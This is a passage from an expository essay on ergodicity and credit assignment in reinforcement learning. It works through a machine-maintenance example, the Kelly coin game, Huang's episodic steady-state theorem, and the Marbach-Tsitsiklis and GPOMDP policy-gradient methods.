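For the workshop, this average is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot(-5) = 7.5$ a day, whatever state the machine starts in. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the average, unlike the plain sum of rewards, stays finite without discounting.

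The *mixing time* is, roughly, the number of steps after which the starting state no longer affects which state the process is likely to be in. Take two workshops that follow the same policy, one starting with a Good machine and one with a Worn machine. Let $a$ be the daily chance that a Good machine becomes Worn and $b$ the chance that a Worn one becomes Good. After $t$ days, the two workshops' probabilities of having a Worn machine differ by $|1-a-b|^t$. Under the policy above, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, so the difference is below one percentage point after three days.

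If an agent services a Good machine 99% of the time and a Worn machine only 1% of the time, then $a = 0.002$ and $b = 0.01$, and the same drop takes 382 days. This chain is also ergodic. An action affects later states only through the state it leads to, so the mixing time limits how long the action can affect later rewards. Ergodicity alone doesn't determine whether that limit is three days or a year, so knowing that the effects eventually fade is little help to an agent that must match rewards to actions within a month.

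### Conditions on every policy and on some policy

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so the properties of one chain are not enough. The machine has four policies without random choice:

| When Good | When Worn | What happens in the long run | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | service | moves between Good and Worn | 7.5 |
| run | run | stays Worn | 4 |
| service | service | stays Good | −5 |
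| service | run | stays as it started | −5 from Good, 4 from Worn |

Under the last policy, Good and Worn are two separate recurrent classes. The agent stays in whichever state it starts in, so its average reward depends on that state.

Researchers classify decision processes by how much of this behaviour they allow. The policies in these definitions are *stationary*, meaning that action probabilities depend only on the state and do not change over time.

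| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy produces an irreducible chain, usually also an aperiodic one |
| Unichain | Every policy produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states |
| Communicating | From any state, some policy can reach any other state |
| Weakly communicating | There is a set of states that no policy can leave, and within it some policy leads from any state to any other; all states outside the set are transient under every policy |

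*Communicating* is a much weaker condition than *ergodic*. A process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy eventually leads from the first to the second, and ergodic if every policy does. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) stresses this difference. An ergodic process is both unichain and communicating, but a communicating process need not be unichain. Any process that is unichain or communicating is also weakly communicating.

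The machine is communicating, because running can take it from Good to Worn and servicing takes it back. But the policy "service when Good, run when Worn" keeps it forever in the state where it started, so it is not unichain. One such policy is enough to violate the unichain condition, even if no sensible agent would follow it. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* considers the condition too strict for this reason. Its example joins two unichain worlds by one passage in each direction. A policy that uses neither passage keeps the agent in whichever world it started in, so the joined world is generally not unichain.

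The weakly communicating class also allows states that occur only at the beginning. If the workshop bought its machine brand-new, and no action could keep it brand-new or make it new again, the brand-new state would be transient under every policy, but the process would still be weakly communicating. If careless use could wreck the machine beyond repair and careful use could preserve it, the process would meet none of the four conditions.

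Weak communication, one of the weaker conditions, still guarantees the same best achievable average reward from every starting state, although individual policies may produce chains that are not ergodic (*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The workshop can average 7.5 a day from either state. Starting in Worn requires one extra service, which does not affect the long-run average.

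The appropriate condition depends on the task. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) requires a unichain Markov chain for predicting the average reward of one policy, and a communicating process for finding a good policy. Prediction only requires that the policy does not split the states into separate classes. To find a good policy, the agent must also be able to get from wherever it is to the states where that policy would keep it.

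The machine's chain becomes ergodic if the policy gives both actions some chance in both states, because Good and Worn then always lead to each other. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, rely on a general version of this fact. In a weakly communicating process, every policy that gives all actions some chance has exactly one recurrent class, with the same states for all such policies. Only policies that rule out some actions completely can split this class. This lets them prove, without assuming that the process is ergodic, that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from one unbroken stream of experience.

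So an agent that explores gets much of what ergodicity would provide. But if it chooses by a fair coin toss every morning, its reward averages 2 a day instead of 7.5, and if it explores very little, the chain can take as long to mix as the one that needed 382 days.

### One word for several conditions

Authors disagree on what makes a decision process ergodic. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) requires an irreducible and aperiodic chain under every stationary policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) requires "a single recurrent class" and aperiodicity, which allows transient states. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats "ergodic" and "recurrent" as synonyms and does not mention periodicity. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the definition in ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics the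 word comes from, does not involve periodicity either.

The disagreement over whether an ergodic chain may be periodic is mostly harmless. Long-run averages converge in any finite irreducible chain, periodic or not, and periodicity matters only for claims about the state at a particular time. Calling an environment ergodic when only some of its policies produce ergodic chains is more misleading. The machine is ergodic under its best policy, but it is not an ergodic decision process under any of these definitions.

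### Repeated episodes also have a steady state

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) showed that an agent learning from repeated episodes is in a process that keeps returning to the same states, although textbooks often present episodic and ergodic tasks as alternatives. When one episode ends, the agent starts another. Huang treats this endless loop of episodes as a single decision process, in which a reset is an ordinary step from the last state of one episode to the start of the next.

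His theorem needs two conditions:

1. *Homogeneity*: every state that ends an episode leads to the next one with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does there.
2. *Finiteness*: under every policy, episodes end with probability 1 and their average length is finite.

Under these conditions, every policy has exactly one stationary distribution. Whatever state the agent is in, the current episode will end, and because all episodes begin the same way, the next one has some chance of passing through any state the policy can reach. The agent can therefore get from any reachable state to any other within two episodes. The mean return times are finite because episodes have a finite average length. States that the policy never reaches get probability zero.

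A reset can thus restore ergodicity under the policy that split the machine's states in two. Suppose the owner tosses a coin every Monday and delivers either a Good machine or a Worn one. An agent that services Good machines and runs Worn ones will earn −5 a day in some weeks and 4 a day in others. Its long-run average is −0.5 a day, whichever machine came first.

Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test task, violates the finiteness condition if there is no time limit, because the episode ends only when the pole falls and a good enough policy may keep it upright forever. With a time limit, every episode has a maximum length, so the condition holds. Tasks without a maximum length can also meet the condition, for instance if a state can repeat but the chance of a repeat is below 1.

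A process can have a unique stationary distribution without converging to it. If every episode lasts exactly five days, the process is periodic, so day 101 is certainly a Monday and day 102 a Tuesday. The long-run averages settle even though the state probabilities keep cycling from day to day. This is a problem for an algorithm that treats data from a few consecutive steps as a sample from the stationary distribution.

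Huang showed that the process converges if two possible episode lengths have no common divisor above 1. For all other cases, he proposed a perturbation that, with some small probability, adds one step in an empty state before the episode begins. An episode of length $n$ can then also have length $n+1$, and consecutive whole numbers have no common divisor above 1. The empty step carries no reward and no discount, so it changes neither the values of the other states nor their relative frequencies. The trainer can insert the empty steps into the numbering of the recorded data without changing the real environment.

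Convergence may still be slow. Huang measured it on three simulated robots. The state distribution of Hopper, a one-legged robot, settled after about 2 average episode lengths, and that of Humanoid after about 24. For HalfCheetah it fluctuated periodically and never settled. He then let the empty state repeat, so that the process waited there for nearly the length of an average episode. With this stronger perturbation, Humanoid and HalfCheetah settled after about 3 average episode lengths, as did artificial tasks that always went through the same 20 to 2,000 states in order. Huang observed the figure of 3 in these tests but did not prove it.

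The theorem also connects the two measures of performance, since the expected return of an episode equals the average reward per step multiplied by the average episode length. In the earlier example, a week that began with servicing a Worn machine earned 28.7 on average, or 5.74 per day over five days. The two measures may rank policies differently when a policy can change the length of its episodes. For example, a policy that earns 10 in two steps has a higher average reward than one that earns 12 in four steps, but a lower return. Huang warns against treating episode length as a constant during learning. In one run with Hopper, episode length grew sevenfold, and a gradient estimate that left it out became badly wrong in size.

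Huang goes further and suggests that an ergodic continuing task may be episodic, with its recurrent states as hidden ends of episodes. This is a fair description under a single fixed policy, but it fails for the decision process as a whole, because his first condition requires that the agent's action make no difference at the end of an episode. The machine keeps returning to Worn under its best policy, but the agent's choice on a Worn morning still affects what happens next.

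### Ergodic rewards and the coin game

The word has another meaning that has to do with rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a *reward process* ergodic if two averages agree. One is the average over many independent runs at a single time step. The other is the average over time along a single endless run. With $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of run $i$, the condition is

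$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

with probability 1, for every step $t$ and every run $i$.

For finite chains, the two meanings are closely related. If the chain is ergodic, starts from its stationary distribution and gives a reward that depends only on the transition, the rewards are ergodic. If it has one recurrent class and is aperiodic but starts from another distribution, the averages still agree in the limit of late steps. The converse fails because an environment that always gives a reward of 1 has ergodic rewards even if its states never mix. In the machine example, the averages can differ. If many workshops start with Good or Worn machines in equal numbers and all follow "service when Good, run when Worn", the average over workshops is −0.5 a day, but each workshop's own average over time is either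 −5 or 4.

Baumann and colleagues' main example is a coin game. A player starts with 100 and chooses what fraction $\alpha$ of current wealth to stake each round. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth therefore grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05\alpha$ per round, so staking everything looks best, with 5% growth.

After two rounds of betting everything, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, as the expected growth implies, but three of the four players have lost money. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. After 1,000 rounds, expected wealth is above $10^{23}$, while the median player has practically nothing. The expected value comes entirely from rare runs of luck, since a player needs at least 558 heads to come out ahead and only about one in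 7,000 gets that many.

To find the stake that does best over a long single run, add up logarithms. Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average growth per round settles at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1+0.5\alpha) + \ln(1-0.4\alpha)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.5(1-0.4\alpha) = 0.4(1+0.5\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 0.25$. This is the Kelly criterion, a result from 1956.

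| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |

The result about finite chains does not apply to this game. The reward depends on the player's wealth, so wealth has to be part of the state, and then there are infinitely many states and no stationary distribution. With infinitely many states, returning to the same state is not enough for ergodicity. If the player stakes half their wealth each round, a win multiplies it by 1.25 and a loss by 0.8, so a win and a loss cancel exactly. The player's wealth is then certain to keep returning to 100, but the expected wait for the next return is infinite.

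### What agents learned from the game

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained an agent on the game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025, down from an initial 100. Staking everything would have left the typical player with far less.

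The mean over the 100 runs was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because a larger sample includes more of the rare lucky runs. Even a million runs give a poor estimate of expected wealth in such a game. A constant stake of 25%, which is much less risky, gives an expected wealth of about 25 million after 1,000 rounds.

They then replaced the reward with the change in the logarithm of wealth and trained PPO again. The median rose to 5,645, a large improvement, although a constant stake of 25% would typically reach about 50,000. In some training runs the agent got stuck staking nothing, which kept its wealth at 100.

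The logarithm can be chosen for this game because the rules are known. For other cases, Baumann and colleagues proposed learning a suitable transformation from data. They record a run, estimate how the typical size of a reward changes with the return collected so far, and stretch or compress the scale of returns until the steps have about the same variance at every level of return. In the coin game, the size of a step is proportional to wealth $R$, so the transformation is the integral of $1/R$, which is again the logarithm. With a transformation learned this way, the median was 17,517.

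They also tested the idea with REINFORCE on two standard tasks, changing the robot between training and testing. The transformed version did slightly better than the ordinary one at balancing a pole twice as long as the one used in training. Only the transformed version succeeded at reaching a target with a robot arm that had been given a longer link. The comparison is based on five runs of each algorithm, and because the robot changed, it measures robustness more than ergodicity.

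The later review, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describes two more remedies. One adds the long-run growth rate to the usual objective and estimates it from the geometric mean of a sliding window of recent rewards. The other gives the agent the same choice many times within one training episode and carries its wealth from one choice to the next. Both improved results in the coin game. All three remedies have so far worked only in simple environments, and the geometric-mean method cannot handle continuous actions.

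Switching to the average reward does not help. The average reward is defined by taking the expected value first and then letting time go to infinity, and in the coin game the rare winners already dominate the expected value. Baumann and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising the average reward would still stake everything.

### A choice of objective

In the coin game, which is often grouped with failures of ergodicity, each reward directly follows the stake that produced it, so the agent's difficulty isn't in matching rewards to actions. Every training episode starts again from 100 with fresh coin tosses, so the episodic assumption holds completely. A loss reduces what the agent can stake later, but the expected return accounts for that correctly, and staking everything still maximizes it when calculated by hand, without any learning. An agent with perfect credit assignment would therefore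 stake everything and end up even poorer than the PPO agent.

The agent has to maximise a different quantity, and the 2023 paper describes the problem as a choice of optimisation criterion. The same PPO algorithm learned a winning policy once the reward was the change in log wealth. Economists would call the logarithm here a *utility function*, a rule for how much an amount of money is worth to someone. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that when wealth grows by multiplication, maximising its long-run growth rate and maximising expected logarithmic utility recommend the same choices.

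Whether growth is the right objective is a separate dispute, which began in economics. The physicist Ole Peters, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had argued that expected utility theory wrongly assumes ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that the theory only ranks probability distributions over outcomes and assumes nothing about processes in time. They also gave an example in which the growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

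- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, with certainty.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$.

Process A has the higher growth rate because the logarithm gives so much weight to the rare disaster in B. After three rounds, though, A leaves less than half a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability above 0.999. Almost everyone would choose B. The long-run growth rate describes what happens over very many rounds, so using it to choose between processes that run for only three can lead to near-certain ruin. The designer of a reinforcement learner therefore has to know how long the agent will run before deciding whether to reward growth.

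The coin game makes credit assignment harder in one respect, because its noise takes many episodes to average out. If the agent bets all its wealth each round, the variance of wealth relative to the square of its mean grows by about 18% per round. For a game of 100 rounds, the agent would need about two billion episodes to estimate expected wealth with a standard error of 10%.

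## Learning from one unbroken stream of experience

An agent that cannot reset its environment can treat each stretch between successive visits to a recurrent state, called a *regenerative cycle*, as an episode. Under a fixed policy, these cycles are independent and identically distributed, so the agent can average over them.

### Cycles in the workshop

Under the policy that runs a Good machine and services a Worn one, we can treat every Good morning as the start of a new cycle. With probability 0.8 the machine is Good again the next morning, so the cycle lasts one day and earns 10. With probability 0.2 it is Worn and the agent services it, so the cycle lasts two days and earns 5. On average a cycle earns $0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 5 = 9$ over 1.2 days, or 7.5 a day, which matches the figure from the stationary distribution. Cycles from Worn to Worn earn an average of 45 over six days, which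 is also 7.5 a day.

The derivation of REINFORCE needed the reset only to make the probability of the start state independent of the policy. A recurrent state does this too, because every cycle starts in that state with probability 1.

But the weekly episodes always lasted five days, whereas the agent's actions change the length of a cycle. Suppose the agent always runs a Good machine and services a Worn one with probability $p$ each morning. Cycles from Good to Good then look like this:

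| $p$ | Reward per cycle | Days per cycle | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 88.2 | 21 | 4.2 |

An agent that maximised its reward per cycle would stop servicing the machine. Each cycle ends on the morning when a service starts to bring a benefit, so the cycle's reward includes the full cost of the service but none of that benefit.

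Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998), in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*, solve this by subtracting the average reward from each day's reward before adding up the cycle. At $p = 0.5$ the average reward is 7. Servicing a Worn machine earns −5, or −12 after the subtraction, and ends the cycle. Running it earns 4, or −3 after the subtraction, but the machine is still Worn the next morning, and the expected total from a Worn morning to the end of the cycle is −15. Running therefore comes to −18, which is 6 worse than servicing. Running brings in 8 more reward before the cycle ends, but it also makes the cycle two days longer on average, which means subtracting another 14.

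### A learning rule with a guarantee

The agent does not know its average reward, so it has to estimate it while it learns. Marbach and Tsitsiklis give one version of their method that changes the policy once per cycle and another that changes it at every step. The second version relies on an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that decides how much credit each gets from the next reward. Here the trace $z$ is a list with one entry for each adjustable number in $\theta$. The agent also keeps an estimate $\tilde{g}$ of its average reward. It proceeds as follows:

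1. On a visit to the chosen recurrent state, it sets $z$ to zero.
2. After each action, it adds $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the action more likely, to $z$.
3. When the reward arrives, it changes $\theta$ by $\alpha_t\,(R_{t+1} - \tilde{g})\, z$, where $\alpha_t$ is a small step size, and moves $\tilde{g}$ towards $R_{t+1}$ by the fraction $\alpha_t$ of the difference.

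The agent thus credits each reward to all the actions since the last visit and to no earlier ones. For a policy with $K$ parameters, it needs to store only $2K+1$ numbers, however long the cycle lasts.

The estimate $\tilde{g}$ can lag behind the true average because the policy keeps changing, and a wrong estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction. In the workshop, servicing a Worn machine gets $(\tilde{g} - 4)/p$ more credit than running it. An agent that starts with $\tilde{g} = 0$ will first learn to leave Worn machines alone, and will start learning to service them only when $\tilde{g}$ passes 4. In a later version of *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*, Marbach and Tsitsiklis stress that a single cycle gives a biased estimate of the gradient because $\tilde{g}$ can differ from the true average.

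They prove that the error still dies out. The proof is long, but they also give a rough argument that ignores the noise. If the estimate $\tilde{g}$ starts below the true average, it cannot overtake it, because whenever the two are equal the policy follows the true gradient, so the true average rises while the estimate stays still. The estimate therefore never falls, and since rewards have an upper limit, it must settle at some value. The true average must settle at the same value, and from then on the agent follows the true gradient. An estimate that starts too high falls until it either settles or meets the true average.

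According to the theorem, with probability 1, the average reward converges and its gradient goes to zero. The agent thus ends up at a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, though a very different policy might be much better. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$. It also requires that every policy the agent could adopt, or approach in the limit, produces an aperiodic chain, and that a single state is recurrent under all of these policies.

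The machine doesn't meet the last requirement. It never returns to Good if the agent always runs it, and never returns to Worn if the agent always services it. Marbach and Tsitsiklis suggest keeping the probability of every action above some small minimum, which makes Good recurrent under every policy the agent can reach. They also recommend the minimum because methods of this kind can settle on poor policies when the agent has hardly tried the actions that better policies need.

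### When the state returns too rarely

Baxter and Bartlett identify two weaknesses in methods that wait for a recurrent state. One is that the wait tends to grow with the number of states. If the workshop has many machines that wear out independently, and the agent services each one when it is Worn, the workshop's most common state is the one in which every machine is Good. This state comes back every 38 days on average with 20 machines, and every 83 million days, or about 227,000 years, with 100.

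The wait also depends on the policy. An agent that neglects its machines at first will often find every machine Worn in the morning. Once it has learned to service them, this will almost never happen, and a trace that it resets only on such mornings will keep growing.

The other weakness is that the agent may not recognise the state. If it sees only the day's takings, it can infer from takings of 10 that the machine was Good this morning, but the probability that the machine will be Good tomorrow is only 0.8. An agent that began a new cycle after every such day would be wrong one time in five, and would then clear its trace just when the wear from that day's run began to cost money.

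The workshop with 100 machines takes 227,000 years to return to its exact state, but after six days the condition in which the machines started changes the probability of any event by less than one percentage point. The consequences of an action are therefore over within about a week. Instead of waiting for the state to return, an agent could stop crediting an action with rewards after a while. The resulting estimate of the gradient is biased because it leaves out any later consequences. Baxter and Bartlett think it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get an unbiased estimate from simulation alone without access to a recurrent state.

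### GPOMDP

One way to cut off the credit is to keep a list of the last $n$ actions and share each reward among them. This requires storing $n$ directions, each with one number for every policy parameter. Letting the credit fade takes much less memory. Marbach and Tsitsiklis proposed fading credit as a modification of their own rule but left the analysis for later, and Kimura, Yamamura and Kobayashi had published a similar algorithm in 1995. Baxter and Bartlett analysed it in detail under the name GPOMDP, for the gradient of a partially observable Markov decision process.

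GPOMDP has one setting, a decay factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a trace $z$ and a gradient estimate $\Delta$ that are both zero. It then repeats three steps under a fixed policy:

1. It receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$.
2. It shrinks the old trace and adds the new action: $z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$.
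3. It receives the reward and updates the running average of reward times trace: $\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\big(R_{t+1} z_{t+1} - \Delta_t\big)$.

There is no reset anywhere, either of the environment or of the trace. The agent stores two numbers for each parameter of the policy and never needs to know the state. If we collect the terms that belong to one action, its credit is

$$R_{t+1} + \beta R_{t+2} + \beta^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

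which has the same form as a discounted return. With $\beta = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps after the action counts for about 37% of its size, and one 500 steps after it for less than 1%.

Baxter and Bartlett assume that every setting of $\theta$ gives a chain with exactly one stationary distribution, and hence one recurrent class. When estimating a single gradient, they consider this mostly a convenience, since any finite chain ends up in some recurrent class anyway. They acknowledge that the assumption is more restrictive for learning, because the recurrent class cannot change as the policy changes. They also write that it makes the state probabilities converge from any start, but this is true only if the chain is also aperiodic, a condition that Marbach and Tsitsiklis state separately. This omission has little effect on the main result, because fading credit smooths out regular cycles.

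### What the fading leaves out

A change of policy affects the average reward $g$ through the frequency with which the agent visits each state. Baxter and Bartlett split this effect into two parts. Write $w(s)$ for the stationary probability of state $s$, $p(s' \mid s)$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and $J_\beta(s)$ for the expected return from $s$ with discount rate $\beta$. For rewards that depend only on the state,

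$$\nabla g = (1-\beta)\sum_s \nabla w(s)\, J_\beta(s) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s,s'} w(s)\, \nabla p(s' \mid s)\, J_\beta(s').$$

The second sum holds the agent's present mix of states fixed and measures how a change in its next move would affect the discounted rewards that follow. GPOMDP estimates this sum, apart from the factor $\beta$. It omits the first sum, which accounts for how a new policy eventually changes the mix of states.

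The omitted part vanishes as $\beta$ approaches 1, even though the returns $J_\beta$ grow without limit. The part of the returns that grows is the same for every state, and the changes in the stationary probabilities add up to zero, so the growing part cancels.

How close to 1 the decay factor has to be depends on how fast the chain mixes. Baxter and Bartlett prove, under a technical condition on the transition probabilities, that the relative error is at most a constant times

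$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta\,|\lambda_2|},$$

where $|\lambda_2|$ is the share of the starting state's influence that survives each further step in the long run. For one machine under its best policy, this share is 0.2. The number $1/(1-\beta)$ is roughly how many steps the trace reaches back, and the error is small if this reach is well above the mixing time. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, put it more simply and give the bias as proportional to the mixing time multiplied by $1-\beta$. Some bias is tolerable. They point out that a small step improves the policy as long as the estimated direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient.

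A long trace also makes the estimate noisier, but the two papers are inconsistent about how fast the variance grows. Baxter and Bartlett write in a footnote that it grows, roughly speaking, with $1/(1-\beta)$, but later in the same paper they write that it scales as $1/(1-\beta)^2$ and refer to a proof in a separate paper of theirs. Baxter and colleagues also give $1/(1-\beta)^2$. Going from $\beta = 0.99$ to $\beta = 0.999$ multiplies the variance by 10 under the first rate and by 100 under the second.

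Both rates can occur. If the actions have no effect and each reward is a constant plus independent noise, the noise adds variance that grows as $1/(1-\beta)$. The constant adds variance that grows as $1/(1-\beta)^2$, because each action receives credit for about $1/(1-\beta)$ copies of it. An agent can remove the constant by subtracting its average reward as a baseline. GPOMDP as published has no baseline, though the earlier algorithm by Kimura and colleagues has one.

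Baxter and colleagues tested GPOMDP on a three-state problem whose exact gradient they could calculate. The estimates converged quickly to the exact gradient over a large range of $\beta$. They then compared two methods of using the estimates. The first changed the policy a little at every step. The second held the policy fixed until the estimate was accurate enough, then searched along the estimated gradient for the best policy. The second method reliably found a nearly optimal policy within 100 steps of experience, about ten times faster than the first. When they trained a neural network to steer a puck across a plane, the first method was much slower and did not reliably find a good policy.

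### A decay factor that reverses the verdict

A decay factor that is too low can turn a bad action into an apparently good one. Suppose an action earns 1 at once and causes a loss of 0.006 on the next step. The loss then shrinks by a factor of 0.998 per step, so it adds up to 3 over time. The action is therefore worth −2. With a fading trace, its credit is

$$1 - \frac{0.006\,\beta}{1 - 0.998\,\beta}.$$

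The agent would have to try the action the number of times shown in the last column of the table, and refrain from it equally often, to detect the difference at two standard errors. The calculation assumes that each step adds independent noise with variance 1 to the reward.

| $\beta$ | Reach of the trace in steps | Share of the losses missed | Credit | Trials of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
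| 0.99 | 100 | 83% | +0.50 | 1,600 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 33% | −1.00 | 4,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 5% | −1.86 | 11,600 |

The share missed equals the fraction in Baxter and Bartlett's bound, with $|\lambda_2| = 0.998$. The losses fade over about 500 steps, so a reach of 100 steps is too short to get the sign right. A reach of 1,000 steps is long enough, but it gives only half the correct credit. The sign changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.996.

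With $\beta = 0.99$ the agent reaches the wrong conclusion, and it needs less experience to do so than it would need to reach the right one. Further experience only strengthens that conclusion. Baxter and Bartlett's convergence theorem still holds, but it guarantees that the estimate converges to the gradient *with fading credit*, which points the wrong way in this example. The agent could not detect the problem from its estimate alone, and would have to try a larger $\beta$ and accept the extra noise.

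### Does the method have any guarantee?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asked whether policy-gradient methods assign credit without any assumptions about the environment. He had thought they needed episodes, until readers of the essay's first version objected. One commenter suggested a form of REINFORCE without episodes, in which the agent would adjust all its past actions after every reward, giving older actions less weight. The commenter expected this to work to some extent, but doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about it.

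The commenter's suggestion is essentially GPOMDP. Baxter and Bartlett proved that GPOMDP's gradient estimate converges, and that its bias is small if the trace reaches back well beyond the mixing time. Marbach and Tsitsiklis had also proved that an agent can learn in this way while its policy changes, if it clears its trace at a recurrent state. Neither result covers the whole suggestion, because Marbach and Tsitsiklis's theorem does not cover a fading trace, and Baxter and Bartlett's theorems describe the estimate for a fixed policy. Using Baxter and Bartlett's results also requires choosing $\beta$, usually without knowing the mixing time.

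The guess in Demski's revised essay that the method depends on ergodicity is close to correct. Both papers require every policy the agent may adopt to have a single recurrent class, which is the unichain condition applied to those policies. Neither paper requires full ergodicity, which would also rule out transient states.

### Is the decay an assumption or a preference?

In the discussion, Demski first interpreted the decay as a crude model of the world in which rewards are due mostly to recent actions. He then reasoned that undeserved credit averages out, so the method does not depend on that model being right. He concluded that the decay instead expresses how much the agent cares about distant rewards.

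He was right that undeserved credit averages out, as it does with the workshop's Friday grant. But averaging cannot correct the error in the example above. The action really did cause the late losses, but the trace had mostly faded by the time they arrived, so the estimate mostly left them out.

The credit looks like a discounted return, so its decay can be read as a preference for earlier rewards. This reading works for a single decision, but not for an unbroken stream, where the agent faces the decision again and again and the losses from past actions pile up. If someone valued each reward at 99% of one that came a step earlier, the action in the example would be worth +0.5 to them, and taking it once would be no mistake. An agent that takes it at every step, however, comes out ahead for only about the first 200 steps. After that it loses, and its reward falls towards −2 per step. With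 a discount rate of 0.99, this policy is worth about +50 from the first step but −200 from a typical later step. Never taking the action is worth 0 from either step.

Under this second point of view, Baxter and Bartlett use the fact that the discounted return, averaged over the states in which the policy spends its time, equals the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. In the workshop with $\gamma = 0.5$, servicing Worn machines gives $7.5/0.5 = 15$ and never servicing gives $4/0.5 = 8$. Changing the discount rate multiplies both figures by the same factor, so an agent judged in this way should rank the policies the same however impatient it is. Which policy GPOMDP favors does depend on $\beta$, so $\beta$ can't be a measure of impatience here. Baxter and Bartlett make the same point about the algorithm of Kimura and colleagues, which estimates nearly the same quantity and does not give the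 gradient of the expected discounted reward, because it ignores how the policy affects the mix of states.

A discount rate can express a real preference if we judge the agent from a fixed starting point. From a Worn morning with $\gamma = 0.5$, never servicing is worth 8, while servicing whenever the machine is Worn is worth 3.6. But the gradient of that objective differs from GPOMDP's estimate. It also weights a decision made $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a decision at step 1,000 would count for 0.00004 of one at the start. An agent in an unbroken stream would soon learn almost nothing from new experience. To keep learning, it would have to return to the starting point regularly, which requires a reset.

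Demski's first answer was better, at least for an agent without episodes. The decay is an assumption about the world: that the consequences of an action are mostly over after about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. If they are, the policy will be much the same whether the rule is read as patient or impatient.

### What has to come back

Demski also doubted methods that rely on ergodicity because, he wrote, an agent has to get into the same situation repeatedly for gradient estimates to average out. He thought the real world might be ergodic, but that it would take until the heat death of the universe to mix.

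Only the part of the situation on which the policy bases its choice has to recur, though, in circumstances that are representative of the future. The whole world doesn't have to return to the same state, which would take 227,000 years in the workshop with 100 machines. If the policy applies one rule to every machine, the agent makes 100 similar decisions every day and can learn from all of them. The takings of the other 99 machines add noise to the credit for each decision, but they don't bias it.

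The mixing time of the whole world can also overstate how far back the trace has to reach. Suppose the price of the workshop's products drifts up and down over decades, whatever the agent does. The workshop and its market together then take decades to mix, and the bound on the bias becomes useless for any ordinary $\beta$. But no action has consequences that last that long. A Worn machine still affects the takings for only a few days, and a $\beta$ of 0.9 still favours servicing it at ordinary prices. The drift causes a different problem, which is that an agent that has learned only while prices were high has learned how often to service its machines at those prices, and no choice of $\beta$ can make up for its lack of experience with lower ones.

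Demski's objection is strongest where the agent's own actions have slow effects. If running the machines also drains a well that takes fifty years to refill, the trace has to cover decades, and the agent needs many such periods to average out the noise. With a fading trace, the agent's estimate either leaves out the effect of draining the well or is too noisy to use.

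## Whether learned predictions can replace both assumptions

An agent that already knew how much a low well would reduce future rewards could judge a day's pumping by the drop in the water level that evening, instead of waiting decades for the rewards. A critic makes this possible because its prediction of future reward changes as soon as an action changes the state. The agent can then assign credit without waiting for an episode to end or a state to recur.

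### Temporal-difference learning

The return from today equals today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow, so good predictions should have the same relation. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, corrects them when they don't. If $V(s)$ is the predicted return from state $s$, the mismatch after one step is

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t).$$

This is the *TD error*, and the agent adds a small fraction of it to $V(S_t)$. The rule uses the predicted value of the next state in place of rewards the agent has not yet seen, which is called *bootstrapping*.

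In a continuing task, the agent can subtract the average reward $g$ instead of discounting:

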